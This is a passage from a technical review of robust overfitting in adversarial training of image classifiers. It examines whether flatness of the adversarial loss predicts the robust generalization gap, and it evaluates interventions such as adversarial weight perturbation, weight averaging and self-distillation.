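If networks overfit by memorizing particular images, more images should help. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used a standard classifier to label them. The best robust error fell to 40.2%, compared with 46.7% for early stopping alone. Adding this data was the only method they tried that clearly improved on early stopping.

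The final robust error averaged 47.1%, compared with 40.2% at the best epoch. The error varied greatly between epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five. Rice and colleagues attribute most of the gap to this variation and saw no severe overfitting in the learning curve. The lowest error on such an uneven curve is also partly due to luck, so 40.2% probably overstates the improvement.

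Robust overfitting depends on the quality of the training data as well as the amount. Chengyu Dong's group ranked CIFAR-10 images by the probability that an ensemble of networks assigned to the correct label, then trained on the highest-ranked ones. Robust overfitting weakened as the quality of the selected images rose, which their noise formula predicts. But this ranking also selects easy images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noisy labels from that of difficulty.

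Wei and colleagues say that adding generated images to the training data improves robustness but requires far more data and computation. They suggest, but do not test, choosing these images according to the relationships between classes to encourage the network to keep using shared features.

Robust overfitting still occurred in ordinary training setups in 2025. Wei and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with ε = 8/255 and a standard set of training improvements, and it still lost 5.3 points of accuracy under attack. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared 229 models on seven datasets and found that adversarial training improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy and increased the generalization error. This is weaker evidence that robust overfitting persists, because a large final gap between training and test performance can exist even if test performance never declined during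 training. Both studies used conventional image datasets, so their results don't establish whether the decline also occurs in the most robust current models, particularly those trained on large numbers of generated images.

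## Flatness and the robust generalization gap across models

In the training runs that researchers have tracked, the adversarial loss becomes sharper during robust overfitting. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, plotted the loss around the weights at intervals and found that it stayed flat until the best epoch and then sharpened. It is much less certain whether, across networks from different runs, flatness predicts the robust generalization gap, which is the difference between performance on adversarial training images and adversarial test images. Some studies report a strong correlation between sharpness and poor generalization under attack, but the largest found that most flatness measures predict the gap poorly or correlate with it in the wrong direction.

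### Loss curves before and after the best epoch

Wu and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss on training images along filter-normalized random directions, using PGD to generate new adversarial images at each point, as Yamada and colleagues later did. Prabhu and colleagues had reused adversarial images made in advance. Wu and colleagues argue that this badly underestimates the loss at the perturbed weights, and they blame it for the earlier failure to link flatness with generalization. But underestimating the loss makes an adversarially trained network look flatter than it is. If Prabhu and colleagues' plots show adversarial loss, correcting them would strengthen the finding that adversarial training sharpens the loss landscape.

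The main run trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ε = 8/255, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under attack peaked at epoch 103. Until then, the curves were very flat and the robust generalization gap was small, but afterward the curves steepened as the gap widened. By epoch 200, the network classified 84% of adversarial training images correctly but only 43% of adversarial test images.

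Curves along ten random directions looked almost the same. The pattern also held for two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and under a Euclidean bound.

Wu and colleagues also tried two smoother learning-rate schedules and concluded that the loss sharpens when the robust generalization gap grows, whatever the epoch or learning rate. But the learning rates were nearly equal when the gap passed 10 points. This happened after epoch 120 under a cosine schedule and around epoch 175 under a schedule that rose and then fell linearly. The schedules' formulas give learning rates of about 0.035 and 0.042 at those epochs. (The paper reports 0.34 and 0.16, which don't match its formulas.) A low learning rate could therefore have caused both the sharpening and the gap.

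The SVHN run is better evidence that robust overfitting and sharpening don't require a falling learning rate. Test accuracy under attack peaked around epoch 10, and the loss began to sharpen at about the same time, about 90 epochs before the first scheduled drop.

Wu and colleagues also compared ordinary adversarial training with four alternatives: early stopping, TRADES, MART (which puts more weight on misclassified images) and RST (which adds unlabelled images). All four gave a flatter curve and a smaller gap than ordinary training, and the flatter the curve, the smaller the gap. The comparison was made by eye and covers only five methods.

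The early-stopped network had the flattest curve and the smallest gap, but not the highest test accuracy under attack. Its accuracy under attack was about 60% on training images and about 53% on test images, a gap of roughly 7 points, compared with 41 at the end of training. About 24 points of that 34-point difference come from lower training accuracy and 10 from higher test accuracy. A small gap can simply mean that a network has fitted its training data less well. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports that, beyond a certain point, training a network to tolerate larger weight changes lowers its best accuracy under attack.

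### Measures that allow for weight size

Plots like these are hard to compare across networks. Stutz and colleagues found that smaller batches and the Adam optimizer improved robustness but made the curves look less flat. A network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the inputs, looked flat along random directions but very sharp along adversarial ones.

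They therefore replaced the plots with two numbers. Write L_adv(w) for the adversarial loss at weights w, and let ν be a weight change that is at most a fraction ξ of the size of the weights in every layer:

‖ν_l‖ ≤ ξ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

average-case rise = average over random ν of L_adv(w + ν) − L_adv(w)

worst-case rise = max over ν of L_adv(w + ν) − L_adv(w)

Stutz and colleagues call both quantities flatness, but a larger value means a sharper loss. For both, PGD computes new adversarial images at the changed weights. Because the permitted change is proportional to the weights, rescaling the layers leaves both measures unchanged. Rescaling does change the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In one network, it went from 1,990 to either 505 or 7,936, depending on the rescaling, while robustness stayed the same. Across the networks in the study, this eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness.

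The average-case rise is the mean over ten random weight changes with ξ = 0.5, which allows each change to be up to half as large as the layer. The worst-case rise is the largest found in ten attempts, each searching for the weight change and the adversarial images together, with ξ = 0.00075. The average-case measure therefore covers distances more than 600 times as large as the worst-case measure does.

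They computed both measures on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which is unusual because training never minimizes the test loss. They also computed the average-case measure on training images and report that it still predicted the adversarial loss on test images well.

In one ordinary adversarial training run of 150 epochs, both flatness measures worsened along with the adversarial test loss after the first learning-rate drop at epoch 60. Early stopping therefore selected flatter weights than those at the end of the run.

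Across all the networks Stutz and colleagues trained, the average-case rise had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with adversarial test loss and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.87. The worst-case rise had a Pearson correlation of only 0.54. They give a p-value below 10⁻²¹ for the first two correlations, which implies roughly 75 networks or more. The p-value also relies on the networks being independent, but many of them were trained with the same method at different settings.

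Their main table lists 19 training methods. The rows below show some of them, with error rates under AutoAttack for the final weights.

| Method | Test error | Training error | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (varied image transformations) | 54.0% | 47.9% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
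| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimizer that seeks flat regions) | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU (a smooth substitute for ReLU) | 60.0% | 5.6% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

All 19 methods are forms of adversarial training, so the table does not compare them with standard training. The closest comparison is with a network trained with ε = 9/255 instead of 8/255. Its average-case rise was higher than that of ordinary adversarial training (1.33 against 1.21), but its worst-case rise was lower (5.84 against 6.48).

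### How much of the correlation comes from training loss

The flattest networks in the table also fit their adversarial training images worst. Over all 19 methods, the average-case rise has a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with test error and −0.87 with training error, so flatness is more strongly correlated with high training error than with low test error. Holding training error constant reduces the correlation between the average-case rise and test error to 0.22, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 19 methods. Stutz and colleagues don't report this calculation, though they note that many of the successful methods prevent convergence on the training images.

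Adjusting for training error may hide a real effect of flatness. If staying in a flat region stops a network from memorizing its training images, then flatness acts partly through training error, and holding that error constant removes part of its effect. The table can't distinguish this from the simpler possibility that strong regularization limits fitting and produces flatness as a by-product.

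Confidence can also produce a correlation between sharpness and adversarial loss. For example, a two-class network might have a margin under attack of +1 on half the test images and −1 on the other half, so it gets half of them wrong. Multiplying its scores by five changes the margins to +5 and −5 without changing any prediction. A weight change might move each margin up or down, with equal probability, by a fixed percentage of its size.

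| Margins | Error | Loss | Average rise, 10% change | Average rise, 150% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 50% | 0.81 | 0.00098 | 0.21 |
| +5 and −5 | 50% | 2.51 | 0.00085 | 1.28 |

With the large change, the confident network is six times as sharp and has three times the loss, although both networks make the same mistakes. With the small change, it is slightly flatter. The curvature formula for cross-entropy also gives the confident network lower curvature at a single point, but over a large enough distance the effect reverses.

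The measures of Stutz and colleagues correct for the size of the weights but not for the size of the scores. Label smoothing, for example, discourages confident predictions. It almost halved the average-case rise compared with ordinary adversarial training, from 1.21 to 0.65, but lowered test error by only 1.6 points. The correlation of 0.85 is with adversarial loss, which also depends on confidence, so it probably overstates how well flatness predicts mistakes.

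### The Weight-Curvature Index

In symbols, the index that Xu and Zhang derived from curvature and weight size is

WCI = Σ over layers k of √(‖W_k‖² · trace(H_k))

W_k is the weight matrix of layer k, and H_k is the Hessian of the adversarial training loss with respect to W_k. Like relative flatness, the index doesn't change when layers are rescaled.

The index comes from a PAC-Bayes bound, a kind of generalization bound that applies to a network with random noise in its weights. If the noise in layer k has variance σ_k², the two relevant terms are

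‖W_k‖² / (2λσ_k²) + trace(H_k) · σ_k²

where λ is a constant in the bound. The best choice of variance gives √(2/λ) times the layer's contribution to the index.

The second term relies on a quadratic approximation and assumes that gradients are close to zero. Liu and colleagues found that gradients remained sizeable at the end of adversarial training, so that assumption is doubtful. A PAC-Bayes bound also normally requires the noise level of the prior to be fixed before seeing the data. Xu and Zhang avoid this restriction by choosing the noise level from a finite set of values.

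Xu and Zhang tracked the index while training an 18-layer residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. In all three runs, the index followed the robust generalization gap in both loss and error, and it rose during robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the weight norms mattered most early in training, and the Hessian trace mattered most after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. This is further evidence, from a different measure, that curvature increases during robust overfitting. The index also fluctuated a lot, which they say remains poorly understood.

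They then used the index to control the learning rate. Their algorithm adjusted the rate according to the index's value once the index exceeded a threshold after epoch 100. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

| Learning-rate schedule | Best | Final | Decline in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise drops | 53.0% | 46.4% | 6.7 |
| Cosine | 51.0% | 45.0% | 6.0 |
| Cyclic | 52.0% | 50.9% | 1.2 |
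| Controlled by the index | 53.8% | 53.0% | 0.8 |

The index-controlled schedule had the best accuracy at both points, though its final clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with stepwise drops. But the cyclic schedule also avoided most of the decline without measuring curvature. Thresholds from 10 to 100 worked about equally well, so the exact index value at which adjustments begin can't matter much. A useful control would replay the same sequence of learning rates in a new run without computing the index. If that run did equally well, the benefit would come from the schedule and not from monitoring curvature.

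### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, ran a much larger test and got mostly unfavourable results for flatness. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, using three architectures and four training methods (standard training, ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART), and varied the number of attack steps, optimizer, batch size, type of data and use of early stopping. For each network, they calculated a wide range of measures on the training images and compared them with the robust generalization gap at ε = 8/255.

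They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the network with the higher measure in each pair always has the larger gap and −1 if it always has the smaller gap. The table gives the correlation over all pairs and the average correlation between networks that differ only in whether they used early stopping.

| Measure on the training images | All pairs | Only early stopping differs |
|---|---|---|
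| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Estimated sharpness, adversarial images | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, clean images | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, adversarial images | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Average loss, adversarial images | −0.78 | −0.58 |

A correlation of −0.36 means that the sharper network had the smaller gap in about 68% of pairs, ignoring ties. Kim and colleagues conclude that flatness-based measures tend to correlate poorly with the gap and that sharper minima can even have smaller gaps.

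That conclusion is too broad for their results. PAC-Bayes flatness on adversarial images had one of the strongest correlations of any measure in the study, and in the direction the usual view predicts. This measure is usually how much random noise the weights can take before performance on the training images worsens by a set amount. Average-case flatness is how much the loss rises when the weights change by a fixed amount. The two-class example showed that the size of the weight change can determine which of two networks with different confidence looks flatter, so it isn't surprising that these two measures disagree.

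The early-stopping column conflicts with the other studies. Wu's and Stutz's groups both found that early stopping gave flatter weights and a smaller gap. In Kim's collection, models with greater average-case flatness more often had the larger gap. The choice of images may explain the difference. Late in training, a network has a very low loss on its training images, which can make it look flat there. Stutz and colleagues used mainly test images, where an overfitted network has a high loss. But they also report the expected relationship on training images, so this can't be the whole explanation.

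The mix of networks may matter more. Judging by the numbers of settings, 192 of the 1,344 networks had standard training. PGD at 8/255 usually fools such a network on nearly all training and test images, so its gap is close to zero. Its adversarial loss is very high and may also be very sharp. If so, including these networks would lower the correlation between sharpness and the gap, even though their small gap has nothing to do with good generalization.

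In the strongest single result, the network with the lower adversarial training loss had the larger gap in 89% of pairs. This is partly because the gap is test error minus training error, so fitting the training images better widens it unless test error falls just as much. Any flatness measure that rises or falls with training loss will therefore show some correlation with the gap.

### Sharpness and ordinary generalization

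The evidence is no more consistent for standard training. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured how much the clean training loss rises when each weight can change in proportion to its size. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described doesn't affect this adaptive sharpness. They also computed a version that first divides the class scores by their spread, so that a network doesn't look flat just because it is confident.

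The table shows Kendall correlations between adaptive sharpness and clean test error. A positive value means that sharper networks did worse.

| Networks | Sharpness | Scores normalized | Scores not normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet | Worst-case | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet | Average-case | 0.46 | −0.55 |
| 72 CLIP networks, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Worst-case | 0.04 | 0.20 |
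| 50 BERT networks, fine-tuned on MNLI | Worst-case | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 18-layer residual networks, CIFAR-10 | Worst-case | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Worst-case | −0.20 | −0.68 |

CLIP is a model pretrained on images with captions, BERT is a language model, and MNLI is a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Andriushchenko's group trained 200 networks for each architecture in the CIFAR-10 rows and kept those with at most 1% training error.

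Normalizing the scores changed the average-case correlation on ImageNet from −0.55 to 0.46, although the networks and their test errors stayed the same. Without normalization, making the weight change four times as large also changed the correlation, from −0.55 to 0.13.

The CIFAR-10 residual networks did show a strong positive correlation, but only among networks trained with the same data augmentation. Sharpness could not rank networks from different groups. Within each group it mostly reflected the learning rate, since larger learning rates gave flatter solutions. Sharpness can therefore help predict generalization when large learning rates improve it, as they often do for residual networks trained from scratch. When fine-tuning CLIP, large learning rates damage useful pretrained features, and there the flatter networks did worse on unusual images. The correlation between sharpness and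 error on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, was −0.39 with normalized scores and −0.51 without.

A simple regression model shows why no single measure works everywhere. Its coefficients are βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where u and v are the weights. With a suitable scaling of the weight changes, average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. Both measures equal 1 for the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0). For (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), average-case sharpness is 1.6 and worst-case sharpness is 0.4, so this solution is sharper on average but flatter in the worst case. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that the average-case measure is the better guide if only one input matters, and the worst-case measure is better if all of them do.

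Averaging over many training settings can hide such failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures from the study by Jiang and colleagues, which had favoured flatness. It tested whether each measure ranked networks correctly in every training setting, not just on average, and none did across CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

More recently, *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) raised the same concern. It points out that a network's performance on new data barely changes after modest changes to its size, optimizer or stopping point. A measure that captures the real cause of generalization should be similarly stable, but many are not. The paper recommends testing every measure for this fragility. Its argument concerns generalization measures as a whole, so it doesn't show that flatness in the adversarial loss is especially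 unreliable.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Within a single run, the link between sharpening and robust overfitting is fairly convincing, because so much is held fixed. But the learning rate, the training loss and the network's confidence all change together over time, and even the number of epochs since the learning rate drop would correlate with the robust generalization gap. Measuring the same run at more epochs doesn't solve this, because neighbouring measurements are not independent.

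Comparing different methods avoids that dependence on time but introduces other differences. TRADES and ordinary adversarial training minimize different losses, and extra data changes what the network can learn. The loss and the extra data can each affect flatness and generalization separately.

A relationship that holds within every group of networks can reverse when networks from different training settings are compared together, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. Suppose that three networks trained without extra data have a sharpness of 1, 2 and 3 and robust generalization gaps of 30, 35 and 40 points. Three others, trained with extra data, have a sharpness of 4, 5 and 6 and gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points. Within each group, the sharper network in every pair has the larger gap, so Kendall's correlation is 1. Among all six networks, the sharper network has the larger gap in 6 of the 15 pairs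 and the smaller gap in the other 9, so the correlation is −0.2.

Kim and colleagues handle this by fixing one setting at a time and computing the correlation among the networks that share it. This can reveal relationships that hold only for one training method, but the other settings still vary and can produce the same paradox.

Differences in training loss affect all of these comparisons. Within a run, the later network has lower training loss. Across methods, strong regularization leaves it higher, and across settings, architecture, extra data and early stopping all change it. A better test would compare networks with similar adversarial training losses, or train each network until it reaches a set loss, and then check whether the flatter ones do better on test images. Kim and colleagues ran a partial version of this test for another measure, the size of the input gradient, and report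 that it still tracked the gap after they accounted for average loss.

The studies also use different outcomes. Stutz and colleagues mainly predict adversarial test loss, whereas Kim and colleagues predict the difference between test and training error. A network with 50% test error and 10% training error is more robust than one with 60% test error and 55% training error, but its gap is 40 points rather than 5. A measure that correctly ranks the first network as more robust would therefore be wrong about which network has the smaller gap.

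### Early stopping and standard training

Comparing an early-stopped network with the final network from the same run can't show that adversarial training finds flat minima, because both networks were trained adversarially. A flatter early-stopped network is still sometimes taken as a sign that it does. Suppose the average-case rise is 0.4 at the best epoch and 1.2 at the end. If a standard network has a rise of 0.2 on the loss chosen for the comparison, the adversarially trained network is sharper at both epochs, and if the standard network's rise is 2, it is flatter at both. If the standard network's rise is 0.8, the adversarially trained network is flatter at the best epoch but sharper at the end.

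The stopping point also complicates comparisons between values of ε. Robust overfitting gets worse as ε rises from 2/255 to 8/255, and it comes with a sharper loss. If networks train on the same long schedule, those with a larger ε could be sharper at the end simply because they have overfitted more. This could explain part of the rise in eigenvalues that Liu and colleagues found after 200 epochs.

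Overfitting is a less likely explanation for Yamada and colleagues' curves. Their CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255 classified only 63.8% of its adversarial training images correctly. That is close to the 60% of Wu and colleagues' early-stopped network and far below the 84% of Wu's final network, so Yamada's network had probably not overfitted much. Its loss was still steeper than the standard network's, with each measured on its own training loss.

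## Experiments that flatten the adversarial loss

In every comparison so far, flatness changed together with something else, such as training loss, confidence or the learning rate. To separate flatness from some of these factors, researchers add a step to a training procedure that flattens the adversarial loss, and keep the architecture, data and learning-rate schedule the same. If accuracy under attack then improves, the added step caused the improvement.

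If a change to adversarial training flattens the loss and reduces robust overfitting, flatness may not be the reason. The change may also stop the network from fitting its training images, shrink its weights or make it less confident, and any of these could reduce robust overfitting. Comparing several interventions helps, because some may flatten the loss without improving robustness and others may improve robustness in a different way. All the experiments below modify adversarial training, so they can test whether a flatter adversarial loss is useful, but not whether adversarial training finds flatter minima than standard training.

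### Adversarial weight perturbation

The best-known intervention is AWP, which *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* introduced. Its objective is

minimize over w: max over v of (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(w + v; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

where ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l. SAM has the same form for the clean loss, without the attack on the inputs. Each image gets its own δᵢ, but the whole batch shares one v. A training step works as follows.

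1. Run PGD at the current weights w to find an adversarial version of each image in the batch.
2. Hold these images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights.
3. Move each layer's weights uphill along this gradient by γ times the length of the layer's weight vector. The combined move is v.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss again at w + v.
5. Take a descent step with the second gradient and remove v.

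The last two steps amount to

w ← (w + v) − η∇L(w + v) − v

so v affects the weights only through the gradient. Dongxian Wu and colleagues tried repeating the search for adversarial images and weight changes within each step, but this brought little improvement. A single round adds about 8% to the training time.

A one-layer linear classifier with two weights can illustrate a step. Let w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the attack change each input value by up to 0.5. The batch contains the inputs (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), both with label +1. Since both weights are positive, the worst inputs are (1, 0) and (0, −0.25). Their scores are 3 and −1, so the first example is easy and the classifier gets the second wrong. The logistic losses are 0.049 and 1.313.

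The gradient of the average loss is (−0.024, 0.091). With γ = 0.2, which is much larger than in practice, the weights move a distance of 1 uphill, to (2.749, 4.968). The losses there are 0.062 and 1.496, and the gradient is (−0.030, 0.097). With a learning rate of 1, the update gives w = (3.030, 3.903). An ordinary adversarial training step would have given (3.024, 3.909).

The average loss rose by 0.098 between w and w + v, and the slope at w accounts for 0.094 of that. In general, a short uphill move of length r raises the loss by about

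r‖g‖ + ½r² · (curvature along g)

where g is the gradient. AWP therefore penalizes slope first and curvature second, and curvature dominates only near a smooth minimum. The distinction matters because Liu and colleagues found that the gradient remains sizeable at the end of adversarial training.

Dongxian Wu's group also justify AWP theoretically with a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound on adversarial error contains the average rise in error under random weight noise, and AWP reduces the largest rise from any small weight change. But the bound also contains a term that grows as the noise shrinks. Suppose a network with 11 million weights is trained on 50,000 images, and the noise vector is typically 1% as long as the weight vector. By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, this term is above 4,000, although the error can't exceed 1. The paper's version of the formula omits a square, but even that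 version gives about 7. The bound therefore can't explain why such small weight changes help.

### Accuracy with and without AWP

AWP improved accuracy under attack in every setting that Dongxian Wu's group tested with an 18-layer residual network. The table gives accuracy under twenty-step PGD, averaged over five runs. The per-pixel bound is 8/255 and the Euclidean bound is 128/255.

| Dataset | Bound | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, last | AWP, best | AWP, last |
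|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Per-pixel | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| SVHN | Euclidean | 66.9% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Per-pixel | 52.8% | 44.4% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 69.2% | 65.9% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Per-pixel | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean | 41.3% | 35.3% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel bound, the decline from the best epoch to the last shrank from 8.4 points to 0.7. The best accuracy also rose in all six settings, by between 2.6 and 5.8 points. Early stopping cannot achieve this rise, because the "best" column for ordinary training is already the result of ideal early stopping.

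AWP did not always reduce robust overfitting. On SVHN with the Euclidean bound, ordinary training lost 1.8 points after its best epoch and AWP lost 4.8. AWP was still ahead at the end, but only because it had reached a much higher peak. AWP can therefore raise peak accuracy without preventing the later decline.

AWP's effect on clean accuracy depends on the setting. Dongxian Wu and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel bound, it lowered clean accuracy at the best epoch from 85.6% to 82.0%. With the Euclidean bound, it raised clean accuracy slightly.

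The gains were smaller under AutoAttack, which is less likely than PGD to overestimate robustness. With wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 52.6% to 54.0% and that of TRADES from 53.1% to 56.2%. It added only 0.5 points to RST, which trains on 500,000 extra unlabelled images. If AWP works mainly by limiting the memorization of particular images, it should help less when there are many more images. RST without AWP also produced a flatter loss than ordinary adversarial training, so the small gain fits the flatness explanation too.

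### Flatter is not always better

Larger weight perturbations flatten the loss further, but beyond a certain size they make the network less robust. Dongxian Wu's group trained networks with perturbation sizes γ between 0 and 0.02 and plotted the adversarial loss along random directions. Each increase in γ flattened the curve and reduced the robust generalization gap, but at γ = 0.02 accuracy under attack had fallen on both training and test images. AWP clearly improved robustness for γ between 0.001 and 0.005, in both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES.

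In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Chaojian Yu and colleagues report the same decline and suggest that the network has to use part of its capacity to withstand weight changes, which leaves less for withstanding attacks.

Random weight perturbations give a clearer example of flatness without robustness. Dongxian Wu's group replaced the adversarial perturbation in AWP with a random one and varied its size. The loss became flatter only when the norm of the random perturbation was at least 0.6 times that of the weights. At a ratio of 1, the loss was about as flat as with AWP at γ = 0.005, a perturbation 200 times smaller. But random perturbations hardly improved accuracy under attack at ratios up to 0.3, and they reduced it at ratios of 0.6 and above.

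Two methods produced similarly flat curves but very different robustness. Dongxian Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to training accuracy, since a network can't learn much while such large random changes disrupt its weights. They conclude that a flat loss helps only if the network also fits its training images well enough.

The comparison has a weakness because the plots follow random directions, which are the ones random perturbation trains the network to withstand. The loss could still be much sharper in the worst direction than it is with AWP. Stutz and colleagues found that AWP lowered both the worst-case and average-case rise in loss. Similar measurements for random perturbation would show how alike the two networks were.

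AWP greatly raised the training error in the study by Stutz's group. Dongxian Wu's group found that AWP also produced smaller weights than ordinary training in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer network. AWP therefore changes flatness, training fit and weight size together.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging leaves the training steps unchanged. It keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and moves it slightly towards the current weights after each step:

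w̄ ← τw̄ + (1 − τ)w

With weight averaging, only the averaged copy of the network makes the final predictions. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) accepts the argument from earlier work that averaging flattens the adversarial loss and so narrows the robust generalization gap, but shows that the averaged network still overfits. In a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged copy's accuracy under attack fell after the learning rate changed, as its weights increasingly reflected the overfitted weights being averaged.

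This kind of averaging can't preserve the best weights for long. With τ = 0.995 and batches of 128 images, one epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps. After one epoch, the old average makes up 0.995³⁹¹, or about 14%, of the new one, and after two epochs it makes up about 2%. Robust overfitting continues for dozens of epochs, so by the end the average consists almost entirely of overfitted weights.

Averaging the weights still improved robustness in these experiments, both while the network was overfitting and when additional data had removed the overfitting. At least part of its benefit must therefore come from something other than preventing overfitting. It may help by cancelling some of the noise in the individual updates. On a quadratic loss, this would bring the weights closer to the minimum without changing the Hessian.

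Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging, which smooths the weights, with knowledge distillation, which smooths the class scores. They tested the method on five image datasets and with three kinds of adversarial training. They also attacked the networks with adversarial images made for other networks, to check that the apparent robustness didn't come from gradients that had become useless to an attacker.

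Combining averaging and distillation makes it hard to tell which part matters. The method's example command in *Alleviate Robust Overfitting*, the code Chen's group released, turns on both and loads two teachers. According to Chengyu Dong and colleagues, Chen's group found that distillation from an adversarially trained teacher was not enough, and that averaging and a second teacher with standard training were both essential.

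Chengyu Dong's group, however, found that distillation from the adversarially trained teacher alone could curb robust overfitting with well-chosen settings. The full combination no longer prevented overfitting consistently when they changed the epoch at which averaging began or the decay rate τ. Directly averaging the weights is therefore neither necessary nor reliably sufficient to prevent robust overfitting. This doesn't rule out a role for flatness, because distillation may still flatten the loss indirectly.

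### Softer labels from the network itself

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, removed the need for a separate teacher by using the averaged copy of the network to produce a softer label for each training image.

1. Run the averaged network on the image and divide its class scores by a temperature. Higher temperatures make the resulting probabilities more even.
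2. Mix these probabilities with the original one-hot label, giving the network's probabilities a share λ.
3. If the averaged network prefers a wrong class, reduce λ by the difference between its probability for that class and its probability for the correct one.
4. Use the mixed label both to search for the adversarial image and to train on it.

On CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training and λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, which gives the averaged network more weight in the labels as it improves. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the averaged network assigns a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Subtracting the difference of 0.2 reduces λ to 0.6. The new label assigns 0.6 · 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58 to "dog" and 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30 to "cat". The correct class always has the highest probability in the new label.

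The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for 18-layer residual networks with a per-pixel bound of 8/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, final | Self-distillation, best | Self-distillation, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 43.2% | 50.4% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.0% | 19.7% | 26.9% | 24.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.1% | 15.9% | 19.5% | 18.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the decline on CIFAR-10 from 5.6 to 3.2 points and roughly halved it on CIFAR-100. Final clean accuracy rose slightly on both. Combined with TRADES, self-distillation improved accuracy under attack on all three datasets, but the decline on CIFAR-100 grew from 0.9 to 1.3 points.

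Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues also plotted the adversarial loss on CIFAR-10 test images along a filter-normalized random direction, generating new PGD attacks at each point. The curve was flatter with self-distillation than with ordinary training, although the loss was higher on average. They attribute the higher loss to the plot's use of one-hot labels, since training used softer ones.

Soft labels could also explain much of the flatter curve. They discourage confident predictions, which can make the loss look flatter without correcting any mistakes, as in the earlier two-class example. Filter normalization doesn't remove this effect. Dividing the class scores by their spread before plotting the curves would help separate lower confidence from a real difference in how the network responds to weight changes.

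Combining averaging, AWP and self-distillation tests whether they all work only by flattening the loss. If they do, each should add less once the others are in place. Yu-Yu Wu's group report the following accuracies under AutoAttack for 18-layer networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| With averaging | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| With averaging and AWP | 50.7% | 27.4% |
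| With self-distillation | 50.4% | 26.9% |
| With self-distillation and averaging | 50.9% | 27.5% |
| With all three | 51.2% | 28.5% |

On CIFAR-10, adding AWP to averaging gained 0.8 points without self-distillation and only 0.3 with it, which suggests that the benefits of AWP and self-distillation overlap. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.1 and 1.0 points, so the overlap nearly disappears. The differences in the table are too small to show whether the methods share a mechanism.

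### Which examples need the weight perturbation

AWP computes one weight perturbation for the whole batch, and examples with a large loss usually dominate it. To find out which examples the perturbation needs to disturb, Chaojian Yu and colleagues divided the adversarial training images into groups by their current loss and let only one group at a time determine the perturbation.

Perturbing the weights against small-loss images alone eliminated robust overfitting. Perturbing them against large-loss images didn't prevent it and made the network less robust. Yu's group infers that AWP works by preventing the network from memorizing images that are easy to fit.

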